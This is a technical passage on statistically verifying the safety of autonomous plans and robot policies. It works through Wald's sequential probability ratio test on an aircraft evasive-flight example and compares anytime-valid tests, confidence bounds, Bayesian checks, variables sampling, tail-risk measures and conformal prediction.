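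They suggest that the user, or a program that schedules the system's deliberation, could vary δ, α and β to trade accuracy for speed. This is sensible for α, because a higher producer's risk only means more rejected plans, but raising δ can make the test accept more dangerous plans. Suppose a program short of time doubles δ from 0.01 to 0.02 and changes nothing else. The smallest sampling plan shrinks from (1288, 63) to (309, 14), and both risks are still nominally 5 percent. But θ1 has moved from 0.06 to 0.07, so the consumer's risk no longer covers a plan with p = 0.06, which the old settings classed as too dangerous. The new test accepts such a plan about 17 percent of the time, more than three times as often as the old one.

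It would be safer if whoever is accountable for accidents set θ1 and β directly, since together they determine which plans the verifier must almost always reject. The operator can then choose θ0 and α according to how much simulation and replanning the mission allows. Klauenberg and colleagues suggest a similar division for measuring instruments. They would let the consumer's risk and the quality levels vary with the possible harm, and see a case for letting producers set their own risk, since producers pay for both testing and wrongly discarded goods.

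Standard factory values can't replace these decisions. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the standard values as 5 percent for the producer's risk and 10 percent for the consumer's, which it attributes to experience with sampling plans. It advises using a smaller value when the corresponding error would have serious consequences. A buyer who accepts one bad lot in ten may be able to absorb the loss or change suppliers, but an aircraft may be lost if it flies a bad plan.

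According to Broussalian and colleagues, the schemes in the published tables were mostly designed for large military purchases and are not appropriate for checking compliance with safety standards. Many put economic pressure on a supplier over a long series of lots by tightening inspection after poor results. They give the buyer little direct protection against any one bad lot, which is the kind of protection a verifier needs when deciding whether to fly one particular plan.

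Klauenberg and colleagues object even to using the same pair of risks for all measuring instruments. They point out that a faulty power meter in a nuclear plant can do far more harm than a mismarked drinking cup in a fast-food restaurant, yet the European rules apply the same percentages to every instrument they cover.

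## Sequential tests that stop when the evidence suffices

The fixed-size test for the evasive-flight plan takes 1,288 runs and allows 63 failures. The verifier can stop early once the outcome is certain, but even a plan that never fails would need 1,225 runs, because until then 64 failures are still possible. A *sequential test* stops when the evidence is strong enough, which usually happens much sooner. The statistician Abraham Wald published the best-known one, the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), in 1945. It checks the evidence after every run, and its stopping limits account for the repeated checks. Younes and Musliner built their verifier on it, and it accepted the evasive-flight plan after 201 runs.

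### The likelihood ratio and its two limits

The SPRT compares the two ends of the indifference region. Suppose that f of the first n runs have failed. The test divides the probability of that exact sequence of results if p = θ1 by its probability if p = θ0:

R = θ1^f (1 − θ1)^(n − f) / [θ0^f (1 − θ0)^(n − f)].

This is the *likelihood ratio*. It starts at 1, and large values are evidence that the plan is dangerous. Each failure multiplies it by θ1/θ0, and each run without a failure multiplies it by (1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0). With θ0 = 0.04 and θ1 = 0.06, these factors are 1.5 and about 0.979, so it takes about 19 runs without a failure to offset one failure.

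The verifier rejects the plan once R reaches an upper limit A, accepts it once R falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise makes another run. Wald's limits are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

Wald's formulas come from comparing the probability of each decision under θ1 and θ0. Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as likely under θ1 as under θ0, so the total probability of rejection is also at least A times as large. If α′ and β′ are the test's actual error probabilities at θ0 and θ1, then 1 − β′ ≥ Aα′. The same argument for acceptance gives β′ ≤ B(1 − α′). If R always landed exactly on a limit, both would be equalities, and setting α′ = α and β′ = β and solving for A and B gives Wald's formulas.

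In practice R moves in jumps and usually goes a little past the limit, so the formulas are approximate. The two inequalities still guarantee that

α′ ≤ α/(1 − β) and β′ ≤ β/(1 − α).

When both nominal risks are 5 percent, neither actual risk can exceed 5.26 percent. They can't both be above 5 percent, because the inequalities also imply that α′ + β′ is at most α + β. In the aircraft example, the jumps towards rejection are much bigger than those towards acceptance, so the actual producer's risk should be somewhat below 5 percent.

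### The aircraft plan in 201 runs

It is easier to run the test by counting failures. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. Let u = ln(θ1/θ0) and v = ln((1 − θ0)/(1 − θ1)), so that a failure adds u to ln R and a safe run subtracts v. Setting ln R equal to each limit and solving for f gives an acceptance number and a rejection number:

a_n = (ln B + nv)/(u + v) and r_n = (ln A + nv)/(u + v).

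After n runs with f failures, the verifier accepts the plan if f ≤ a_n and rejects it if f ≥ r_n. The two thresholds are parallel lines on a graph of failures against runs, and testing continues while f stays between them.

For the evasive-flight settings, θ = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and α = β = 0.05. The limits on R are 19 and 1/19, u is 0.4055 and v is 0.02105. This gives

a_n = −6.90 + 0.04936n and r_n = 6.90 + 0.04936n.

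The acceptance number is negative at first, so the verifier cannot accept. It passes zero at run 140, the earliest the verifier can accept, and only if no run has failed. Each failure postpones acceptance by about 20 runs, to run 161 after one failure, 181 after two and 201 after three. The verifier can reject much sooner, since eight failures in the first eight runs are enough.

Younes and Musliner's test accepted the plan after 201 runs, three of which had failed. The acceptance number rose from 2.97 to 3.02 on that run, so three failures were few enough for the first time. The likelihood ratio was about 0.0522, just under the acceptance limit of 0.0526. Rejecting the plan at that point would have required 17 failures.

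### What an acceptance certifies

Wald's limits fix the chance of acceptance at the two ends of the indifference region, at about 95 percent for p = θ0 and 5 percent for p = θ1. The rest of the operating characteristic curve takes one more step. For any given p, there is a power h for which R^h neither grows nor shrinks on average from one run to the next:

p(θ1/θ0)^h + (1 − p)((1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0))^h = 1.

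Since R^h starts at 1, its average when the test stops is also 1. Ignoring the overshoot, R^h is then B^h with probability L(p), the chance of acceptance, and A^h otherwise. So L(p)B^h + (1 − L(p))A^h = 1, which rearranges to

L(p) = (A^h − 1)/(A^h − B^h).

(The useful solution is the one other than h = 0. When the average change in ln R is exactly zero there is no other, and L(p) takes its limiting value, which is one half here.)

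For a plan at the threshold, p = 0.05, h is about −0.064 and the chance of acceptance is about 45 percent. For p = 0.055, h is about −0.54 and the chance is about 17 percent. The fixed-size test gave 46 and 19 percent, so the two tests accept plans at almost the same rates and differ mainly in how many runs they take.

An acceptance is therefore weak evidence that p is below 0.05. The 5 percent limit on the consumer's risk applies only when p is at least 0.06, and Younes and Musliner also use 0.06 when they summarize the result as 95 percent confidence. A user who needs protection against every plan with p above 0.05 has to lower the indifference region so that θ1 = 0.05, for example by testing 0.03 against 0.05, which keeps the region the same width.

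### How many runs to expect

The number of runs is now random, and its average is called the *average sample number*. Wald's approximation for it divides the average distance that ln R must travel by its average change per run:

E(n) ≈ [L(p) ln B + (1 − L(p)) ln A] / [pu − (1 − p)v].

The table applies the two formulas to the aircraft settings.

| True failure probability | Chance of acceptance | Average runs, approximately |
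|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 140 |
| 0.024 (the evasive-flight plan) | Over 99.9% | 270 |
| 0.04 | 95% | 660 |
| 0.045 | 79% | 920 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 1,010 |
| 0.055 | 17% | 810 |
| 0.06 | 5% | 580 |
| 0.08 | Under 0.1% | 230 |

The evasive-flight plan's 201 runs were thus a little lucky, as about five failures would have been typical and only three occurred. The test is quick with very good and very bad plans and slow with borderline ones. Its peak comes where p equals the slope of the two lines, here 0.0494, because failures then arrive at just the rate that leaves the evidence unchanged on average. At that point the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and its limiting value is

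−(ln A)(ln B)/(uv) = 2.944² / (0.4055 × 0.02105) ≈ 1,016.

Younes and Musliner also plot the average number of runs for looser settings. By the same formula, the peak drops to about 566 runs if both risks rise to 10 percent, and to about 243 if δ doubles to 0.02 with the risks unchanged. As with the fixed-size test, doubling δ weakens the protection against dangerous plans.

This pattern in the number of runs is convenient for a planner. Early candidates may be badly flawed, and the verifier can reject most of those in a few hundred runs or fewer. Borderline plans need the most runs, but for those the user has said that either answer is acceptable.

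### Where the test is optimal, and where it isn't

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two error probabilities needs fewer runs on average than the sequential probability ratio test, at either p = θ0 or p = θ1. In the example, the sequential test averages about 660 runs at θ0 and 580 at θ1, roughly half of the 1,288 that the fixed-size test needs.

The proof covers a choice between two exact values of p, but a real plan can have any value. When p lies between θ0 and θ1, other tests can need fewer runs on average, sometimes including the fixed-size test. If the user wants both risks to be 0.001, the fixed-size test needs about 4,490 runs. The SPRT averages about 1,730 runs at θ0 and 1,520 at θ1, but its average peaks at about 5,590 between them. Someone who expects many borderline plans and wants very small risks may do better without the SPRT.

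The result also applies only to the average length of a test and doesn't limit how long any one test can run. Even at 5 percent risks, approximating ln R as Brownian motion suggests that about a quarter of the tests at the peak run past 1,288. A test whose length is known in advance may be better for an aircraft with a fixed time to decide.

### Tests that run too long

Wald proved that the SPRT ends with probability 1, but the number of runs it can take has no upper limit. Younes and Musliner suggest a cap of three times the peak average, which is about 3,047 runs in the example. If the test reaches the cap without a decision, Wald's rule rejects the plan if the failure count is at or above the midpoint between the two lines, and accepts it otherwise. At 3,047 runs the midpoint is 150.4, so the plan would be accepted with 150 failures and rejected with 151.

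Younes and Musliner write that a cap this high has a negligible effect on the strength of the test. By the Brownian approximation, fewer than 3 tests in 1,000 reach the cap when p is 0.04 or 0.06, so the cap barely affects the error bounds. At the peak, about 3 in 100 reach it, but neither bound applies there. With a much lower cap, the midpoint rule would decide many tests on weak evidence, and the nominal α and β would no longer hold.

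A test that must either accept or reject a plan can also obscure how weak the evidence was. Younes later proposed a variant that can return "undecided". It applies two tests to the same runs, each covering half of the indifference region. In the aircraft example, one test would compare 0.04 with 0.05 and the other 0.05 with 0.06. The verifier accepts or rejects the plan only if both tests agree, and otherwise reports "undecided". Accepting a plan with p at or above 0.05 would require an error by the first test, and rejecting one with p at or below 0.05 would require an error by the second. The error bounds therefore apply up to the threshold itself. A third bound limits how often plans outside the indifference region get no verdict.

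This approach needs more runs, because each test has to separate values that are only half as far apart. With every risk at 5 percent, a plan with a perfect record would need 282 runs instead of 140, and the evasive-flight plan would need about 600 on average instead of 270. The extra runs seem worthwhile when the user really does mean "below 5 percent", especially for a plan well clear of the threshold. The planner also learns from an undecided verdict that a small improvement to the plan might be enough.

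### Checking predictions of moving obstacles

Kurtz and Lin (2018), in *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance*, applied the SPRT to one component of an unmanned aircraft's control system. A neural network observes a moving obstacle and learns its pattern of motion during the flight. It then predicts a series of ellipses that should contain the obstacle's next positions, and the aircraft chooses a velocity that avoids them. If the obstacle stays inside its ellipses with probability at least θ, and a safe velocity exists, then the chance of a collision over the predicted period is at most 1 − θ. (Here θ is a lower limit on success.)

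To test this, Kurtz and Lin simulated an obstacle on a grid that makes one of nine equally likely moves at each step. A run counted as a success if the predictions held for 20 steps. With α = β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they tested the system against required success probabilities of 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Without measurement noise, the system passed at 0.75 and 0.80 and failed at the two higher levels. With a little noise it also passed at 0.85, and with more noise it passed at all four.

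Kurtz and Lin's explanation is that noisier training data help by making the network less certain, so it draws larger ellipses. The obstacle is more likely to stay inside a larger ellipse, but the prediction is less precise. A pass therefore doesn't mean that the predictions are useful, since a large enough ellipse would always pass but leave the aircraft nowhere to go.

The results are also less precise than the four levels suggest. The noise-free system passed at 0.80, which is evidence against a success probability of 0.75 or less, and failed at 0.85, which is evidence against 0.90 or more. Together, these results put its success probability between 0.75 and 0.90, with a 10 percent risk of error on each side. Kurtz and Lin argue that random motion should be a worst case for a network that depends on regularity. This is plausible but unproven, since an obstacle that moved regularly and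 then suddenly changed course might be harder to predict.

### Stopping at any time

Recent work on robots mostly uses a relative of the SPRT whose error bound needs no approximation. It starts from a property of the likelihood ratio. If p really is θ0, the average factor by which R changes in one run is

θ0 × (θ1/θ0) + (1 − θ0) × (1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0) = θ1 + (1 − θ1) = 1.

R then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By *Ville's inequality* (1939), a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) states the general rule that one may reject the hypothesis once such a process reaches 1/α, with a false-alarm probability of at most α. Such tests are called *anytime-valid* because the bound holds whenever the user decides to stop.

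To limit the consumer's risk, the verifier can use 1/R, which does not grow on average if p is θ1 or more. The verifier accepts the plan once 1/R reaches 1/β, which is 20, compared with Wald's limit of 19. With three failures, this happens at run 204 instead of run 201. The three extra runs replace an approximate bound of 5.26 percent with an exact bound of 5 percent, which still holds if the verifier gives up at any point.

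### Comparing learned robot policies

Robotics researchers usually call a plan a *policy*, and many policies are now neural networks trained on human demonstrations. Testing them on real robots is slow because someone has to reset the scene after each run. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) put the usual number of runs at 10 to 60 and ask whether a new policy succeeds more often than an old one. The SPRT doesn't directly apply because both success rates are unknown, so there are no two exact values to compare.

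Their test, STEP, needs a maximum number of runs and an allowed error α. Before the first run, it divides α equally among the possible stopping points and uses an optimisation program to work out which pairs of success counts are convincing enough to stop on at each point. The program keeps the total error within the share of α released so far. To show the risk of improvised early stopping, Snyder and colleagues also applied a standard fixed-size test after every run, and its false-positive rate rose above the permitted 5 percent.

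They then applied STEP to recorded experiments to see when it would have stopped:

| Comparison | Success rates | Runs recorded per policy | Runs STEP needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, real robot | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, real robot | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, real robot | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Spoon on a towel, simulated | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
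| Aubergine in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The spill experiment compares one policy in unfamiliar and familiar conditions. The simulated tasks use a stricter α of 0.01 each. Together they took 392 runs per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential tests, which gives the headline saving of up to 32 percent. The carrot comparison ended without a decision, and Snyder and colleagues calculate that a gap of that size would require a limit of about 500 runs. Many published comparisons of robots use far fewer runs, so some of the improvements they report may be due to chance.

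A policy can win such a comparison and still not be safe enough to execute. The better towel-folding policy still failed 8 percent of the time, which would exceed the aircraft's threshold. To judge safety, the test has to compare a policy's failure rate with a fixed limit instead of with another policy's failure rate.

A pass-or-fail score also discards information, since a robot that nearly finishes a task scores the same as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces N-SCORE, an anytime-valid test that accepts any score between 0 and 1. The test starts with a value of 1 and, after each pair of runs, multiplies it by 1 + ξ(r1 − r0), where r1 and r0 are the new and old policies' scores and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen from earlier results only. If the new policy is no better, the value does not grow on average, so the test can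 declare an improvement once the value reaches 1/α.

The evaluation used records from five simulated tasks and five real ones, with α = 0.05. Using all the data would take 2,000 simulated runs and 500 real ones. STEP, with pass-or-fail scores, needed 1,280 simulated runs and 376 real ones. N-SCORE, with partial credit for completed subtasks, needed 598 and 286. An older general-purpose anytime-valid test did about as well with the same partial-credit scores, needing 604 and 260, so the reduction on these tasks came mainly from using partial credit. However, partial credit measures average progress, and a policy with better average progress can still fail more often. It would help a safety check only if the score reflected danger, such as how close the aircraft came to being hit.

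An evaluator comparing more than two policies can also choose which one to run next. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines N-SCORE with a rule that directs runs to comparisons that look close to a decision. The study used more than 7,000 recorded runs of over 20 policies. In a comparison of four policies, the method needed about half as many real runs as a standard correction for multiple comparisons. When the evidence is insufficient, the method returns a partial ranking that leaves some policies tied.

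### Testing one candidate against a limit

The closest recent counterpart to plan verification is Dejavu, described in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026). It is a test of whether a policy trained in simulation may replace one that already operates safely in the real environment. Only the existing policy runs there during the test. Dejavu reweights those runs by how likely the candidate was to take the same actions, then calculates an anytime-valid upper bound on the candidate's expected level of unsafe behaviour, such as speeding or entering a hazardous area. The candidate replaces the existing policy as soon as the bound falls below a fixed limit. If that hasn't happened when the data budget runs out, the existing policy stays.

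Dejavu has no indifference region. It takes longer to test a candidate whose cost is close to the limit, and Tangri and Calliess show that when random variation dominates, the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit. The number of runs depends on the error probability only through its logarithm. The fixed-size tests showed the same pattern.

The test limits the chance of approving an unsafe candidate, but not the chance of rejecting a safe one. Tangri and Calliess say that many candidates that are safe by too small a margin use up the data budget and are rejected. They tested Dejavu on three benchmarks, with 20 training runs on each, using a second simulator in place of the real environment. Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A similar method built on fixed-size tests was also safe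 but hardly improved on its starting policy.

The cost in Dejavu is an average over time that counts later costs less, not the probability of reaching a failure state, so a limit on it doesn't directly give a value of θ. The reweighting also assumes a known maximum for the weights. If the true weights can exceed it, the method caps them and may underestimate the candidate's cost, which could let an unsafe candidate pass.

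Like the SPRT, Dejavu assumes that the environment stays the same throughout the test. A simulator can ensure this, but the real world may change between the first run and the last. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) drops this assumption but provides a weaker guarantee. With high probability, the risk of each controller setting it certifies was below the limit at some moment before certification, but not necessarily at the moment of certification. The method therefore adds a safety buffer before using the certified setting to control the system.

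## Other checks: intervals, Bayesian estimates, safety margins and exact computation

The sequential test accepted the evasive-flight plan after 3 failures in 201 runs. At the 5 percent level, acceptance alone rules out only failure probabilities of 0.06 or more, and it would have supported the same conclusion after 42 failures in 991 runs. The counts contain more information, which other methods can use to judge how low the failure probability p is likely to be. Some methods also use measurements from each run, such as how close the aircraft came to being hit, and others compute p without any runs.

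### Upper bounds from the failure count

An *upper confidence bound* at the 95 percent level comes from a procedure whose result falls below the true p at most 5 percent of the time, whatever p is. For pass-or-fail runs, the exact bound is the p at which 201 runs would produce three or fewer failures with a probability of 5 percent:

Σ C(201, k) p^k (1 − p)^(201 − k) = 0.05, for k from 0 to 3.

The solution is about 0.038, which is the smallest θ1 for which the sampling plan (201, 3) keeps the consumer's risk within 5 percent, so this calculation is the fixed-size test in reverse.

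The textbook normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed failure rate of 1.5 percent, which gives a 95 percent upper limit of 2.9 percent. This limit is too low, because a plan with a true failure rate of 2.9 percent would have three or fewer failures in 201 runs about 16 percent of the time, rather than 5 percent. The approximation is poor when only three runs have failed.

*Hoeffding's inequality* errs in the opposite direction, giving a bound that is too high. Under this inequality, the chance that the observed rate falls at least t below p is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 0.086 for 201 runs, so the bound is 1.5 + 8.6, or about 10.1 percent. The bound is loose because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at p = 0.5, and rare failures vary far less. Even with no failures, Hoeffding's bound needs 600 runs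 to get below 5 percent, while the exact bound needs 59. The Chernoff bound, a sharper inequality of the same family, takes the observed rate into account and gives 4.6 percent. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, where the binomial formula does not apply.

### When the results decide when to stop

All these bounds assume that the number of runs was fixed in advance, but in the aircraft test the results determined when to stop. The sequential test accepts a plan as soon as its failure count is low enough, so the observed failure rate of an accepted plan tends to be lower than its true rate.

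The effect is large if the verifier stops as soon as the bound is low enough. Suppose it recalculates the exact bound after every run and accepts the plan once the bound falls to 5 percent. This happens at run 59 if there have been no failures, at run 93 after one, at run 124 after two and at run 153 after three. A plan with p = 0.05 has a 4.8 percent chance of passing at run 59 and a 10.6 percent chance of passing by run 153. With no limit on the number of runs, the verifier would eventually accept it.

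If the stopping rule is known, the bound can be corrected for it. The sequential test's most favourable outcomes are acceptance after 140 runs with no failures, after 161 with one, after 181 with two and after 201 with three. The probability of getting one of these four outcomes is 5 percent when p is about 3.9 percent, which is therefore the corrected bound. The correction is small here. If p is just above 3.8 percent, the uncorrected bound is too low about 5.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

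A *confidence sequence* gives a bound that holds at every run simultaneously, so nobody has to know the stopping rule. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. One can build such a sequence from the likelihood ratio of the previous section. Choose a low failure probability u before the first run. For each p above u, calculate

M(p) = u^f (1 − u)^(n − f) / [p^f (1 − p)^(n − f)].

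If p is the true value, M(p) behaves like the gambler's money in a fair game, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The verifier rules out every p for which M(p) is 20 or more. With u = 0.02, the upper bound after 201 runs is 4.7 percent. To avoid relying on a single guess for u, the verifier can average the numerator over all values of u below p. M(p) still behaves like money in a fair game, and the bound becomes 5.2 percent.

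| Method | 95% upper bound on p | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2.9% | Many failures, so it is unreliable here |
| Exact binomial | 3.8% | A fixed number of runs |
| Exact, corrected for stopping | 3.9% | A known stopping rule |
| Chernoff | 4.6% | A fixed number of runs |
| Confidence sequence, averaged over u | 5.2% | Nothing about when to stop |
| Hoeffding | 10.1% | A fixed number of runs |

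If the user requires p to be below 0.05, the corrected exact bound establishes this, but the confidence sequence narrowly fails to. The confidence sequence is somewhat less precise because it lets the verifier stop at any time, which is unnecessary if the verifier will follow a known stopping rule.

### Bayesian estimates

A confidence bound describes how often a procedure errs, but it doesn't give the probability that this particular plan is dangerous. Calculating that probability requires a *prior*, a distribution of beliefs about p before the runs. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the results, p³(1 − p)^198, to give a *posterior* distribution.

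The beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1), is a convenient prior. After f failures in n runs, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + f, b + n − f) posterior. The table compares a uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally plausible, with a sceptical prior that suits a planner whose candidate plans fail in about one run in ten.

| Prior | Posterior | Mean of p | 95% upper limit | Chance that p exceeds 0.05 |
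|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 199) | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Sceptical, Beta(5, 45) | Beta(8, 243) | 3.2% | 5.2% | 6.5% |

If the user requires 95 percent certainty that p is at most 0.05, the plan passes under the first prior and fails under the second. The sceptical prior has as much influence as 50 extra runs with five failures, which matters when there are only 201 real runs. After several thousand runs, the two priors would give nearly the same answer. The prior could come from the planner's record with earlier candidates, if the new candidate comes from the same kind of search.

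The posterior does not depend on why the runs stopped, since the stopping rule doesn't change the likelihood, but this does not guarantee the verifier a low error rate at every value of p. With the uniform prior and a requirement of 95 percent certainty, a plan with no failures passes after 58 runs, compared with 140 for the sequential test. A plan with p = 0.05 has a 5.1 percent chance of passing at run 58, and it can also pass at later checks. The 95 percent is an average over plans drawn from the prior, so the Bayesian check needs fewer runs partly because it gives a different guarantee from the sequential test.

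Bayesian statistical model checking turns this calculation into a test. A common version uses the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the results if the requirement holds divided by their probability if it doesn't, each averaged over the prior. The verifier keeps making runs until the factor is high enough to accept or low enough to reject. For the aircraft, the factor in favour of "p is at most 0.05" is about 2,250 with the uniform prior and 134 with the sceptical one. The first number is so large partly because the uniform prior spreads the alternative, "p is above 0.05", over values up to 1, most of which are implausibly high for this plan and predict the results poorly.

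Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, apply a Bayesian test to robots that move at random on a grid. Their requirements concern several executions at once, such as a limit on the chance that two robots collide. They report that their method needed fewer runs and less time than the SPRT at the same confidence level. This is compatible with the SPRT's optimality, which holds only at the two ends of the indifference region. They also found that the choice among several beta priors had little effect on verification time. In the aircraft example, however, the prior changes the verdict.

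### Using the size of the safety margin

*Variables sampling* replaces the pass-or-fail score with a measured safety margin. For the aircraft, the margin could be the time left on the hit clock when the aircraft gets clear. In the earlier failed run, the aircraft would have got clear 15 units too late, so the margin was −15.

Suppose the margin follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. The failure probability then depends only on the mean, so the verifier can accept the plan if the average margin is at least kσ. With z defined as for the fixed-size tests, the two error bounds give

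n = [(z_α + z_β) / (z_θ0 − z_θ1)]² and k = (z_α z_θ1 + z_β z_θ0) / (z_α + z_β).

For the aircraft's settings, this requires 282 runs, compared with 1,288 for the fixed-size pass-or-fail test. If the verifier must also estimate σ from the runs, n grows by a factor of about 1 + k²/2, to roughly 670.

NASA considered this method because verifying spacecraft requirements by pass or fail can take a lot of computing. In *Probabilistic Requirements (Partial) Verification Methods Best Practices Improvement Variables Acceptance Sampling Calculators*, Johnson and White (2012) checked published versions for several distributions by simulating each test 100,000 times at each of two failure probabilities, θ0 = 0.001 and θ1 = 0.005. They set the producer's risk at 20 percent and the consumer's risk at 10 percent.

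| What the test assumes about the measurement | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail only, one failure allowed | 777 |
| Normal, known spread | 18 |
| Normal, estimated spread | 88 |
| Exponential, must stay above a minimum | 2 |
| Exponential, must stay below a maximum | 66 |
| Weibull with shape 10, must stay below a maximum | 156 |
| Weibull with shape 0.2, must stay below a maximum | 4,368 |

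The two-run test works because an exponential distribution has a single unknown parameter, and its mean must fall to about a fifth of its value for p to rise from 0.001 to 0.005. But two runs are too few to establish that the distribution is exponential. Johnson and White note that establishing the distribution's shape may take more runs than the test. Strong skew can also remove the advantage of variables sampling, which in the last row needs more than five times as many runs as pass-or-fail testing.

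A test can exceed its stated error rates if its formula is wrong or if it assumes the wrong distribution. One published method for the inverse Gaussian distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, accepted bad cases 38.2 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. This confirmed an error that Johnson and White had found in the method's derivation. When Johnson and White applied the normal-distribution test to the same kind of data, it rejected good cases 74.3 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. The normal curve has a fatter lower tail than the true distribution, so the test overestimated the danger.

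The aircraft has the same problem. For a single threat, ignoring the time limit, the margin has a mean of 57.5 units and a standard deviation of about 52.5. A normal distribution with those values would put the chance of a hit at 13.7 percent, but the true figure is 6.2 percent. In another system, assuming a normal distribution could underestimate the risk and make a dangerous plan look safe. With 88 runs and failure probabilities of 0.001 to 0.005, most tests contain no failures, so the verdict depends on extrapolating beyond the margins seen in the runs. Johnson and White therefore recommend starting with the pass-or-fail test and using variables sampling only if the pass-or-fail test needs more computation than is available.

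### Tail-risk measures

A limit on p does not reflect how bad the failures are. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes measures borrowed from finance that focus on the worst outcomes. The measures are applied to a score X that rises with danger, such as the negative of the distance to an obstacle. Here we assume that a run fails when X is above zero.

*Value-at-Risk* (VaR) at level b is the smallest number x for which the cost is at most x with probability at least 1 − b. Requiring the VaR at level 0.05 to be at most zero is therefore the same as requiring p to be at most 0.05. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction b of outcomes. It is never lower than VaR, so a limit on it is stricter. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* is stricter still. It is the smallest value of (1/z) ln(E[e^(zX)]/b) over all z > 0, where X is the cost and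 E denotes the average, so extreme costs weigh exponentially more.

The VaR of combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two aircraft fly independently, each with a 4 percent chance of being lost, and the cost is the number of aircraft lost. At the 5 percent level, each aircraft has a VaR of zero, but the pair has a VaR of one because the chance of losing at least one is 7.8 percent. CVaR never exceeds the sum of the separate values, and in this example it is 0.8 for each aircraft and about 1.03 for the pair. Akella and colleagues point out that this property of VaR limits its usefulness when risks need to be assessed jointly, as they often do in robotics.

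CVaR tells us more than the failure probability only if the cost can take more than two values. If failure has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0, CVaR at level b is p/b whenever the failure probability p is below b, so it only rescales p. CVaR is also harder to estimate than p. The worst 5 percent of 201 runs is about ten runs, and an outcome that never appeared in them could have a cost high enough to raise the true CVaR by any amount. An upper bound on CVaR therefore requires a known maximum cost or an assumption about the tail of the cost distribution.

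VaR needs no such assumption, so *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* treats verification as estimating the VaR of a cost whose distribution is unknown. A simple rule of this kind sorts the costs from a fixed sample of 201 runs and takes the fifth-largest, which is an upper bound on the VaR at level 0.05 with at least 95 percent confidence. With only three failures, the fifth-largest cost is zero or less, so the plan meets the limit. The planner can also use the value of that cost to see how much margin there is.

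### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* also sorts the costs, but its guarantee concerns the next run. Given n *calibration* runs and an allowed chance of error ε, the *calibration quantile* is the cost in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The next run's cost will be at or below this quantile with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof needs only that all n + 1 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new cost is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking.

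For 201 runs and ε = 0.05, the position is 202 × 0.95 = 191.9, rounded up to 192, which gives the tenth-largest cost. The stricter bound on VaR used the fifth-largest. They differ because the conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, as well as over the next run. For any particular set of 201 runs, the true chance that the next run's cost exceeds the quantile is fixed but unknown. If the cost is continuous, that chance is above 5 percent in about 45 percent of calibration sets and above about 7.7 percent in one set out of 20.

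This average is reasonable if each decision uses fresh calibration data. If a verifier calibrates once and then approves a plan for 1,000 flights, an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. Using the fifth-largest cost instead protects against most unlucky sets, but makes the limit more cautious.

The method could help with obstacle predictions such as those Kurtz and Lin tested. It would measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in each calibration run, and the quantile of those distances would set how large the region around each prediction must be. The guarantee would hold even for a poor neural network, though the regions would be larger. It would fail if the aircraft's own manoeuvres changed how the obstacle moved, because the calibration runs would no longer resemble the next one. The guarantee would also fail if the planner adjusted the plan using the calibration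 runs and then reused them to compute the quantile.

### Computing the probability without sampling

Probabilistic model checking avoids sampling error by calculating p from the model. If every delay is exponential, the model is a *continuous-time Markov chain*, and the standard method for a time limit t is *uniformisation*. The program picks a rate Λ at least as high as the total rate of leaving any state. It then imagines a clock that ticks at random with that rate, and builds a matrix P containing the chances of moving or staying put at each tick. The number of ticks by time t has a Poisson distribution, so the probabilities of being in each state at time t are

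Σ e^(−Λt) (Λt)^k / k! × π P^k, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where π holds the starting probabilities. If the process can never leave a failure state once it enters one, the total probability of the failure states at time t is p.

The program can stop adding terms once the remaining Poisson probability is small enough. When Λt is 100, about 160 terms leave an error below one in a million. Estimating p = 0.024 to the same precision by simulation, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 90 billion runs.

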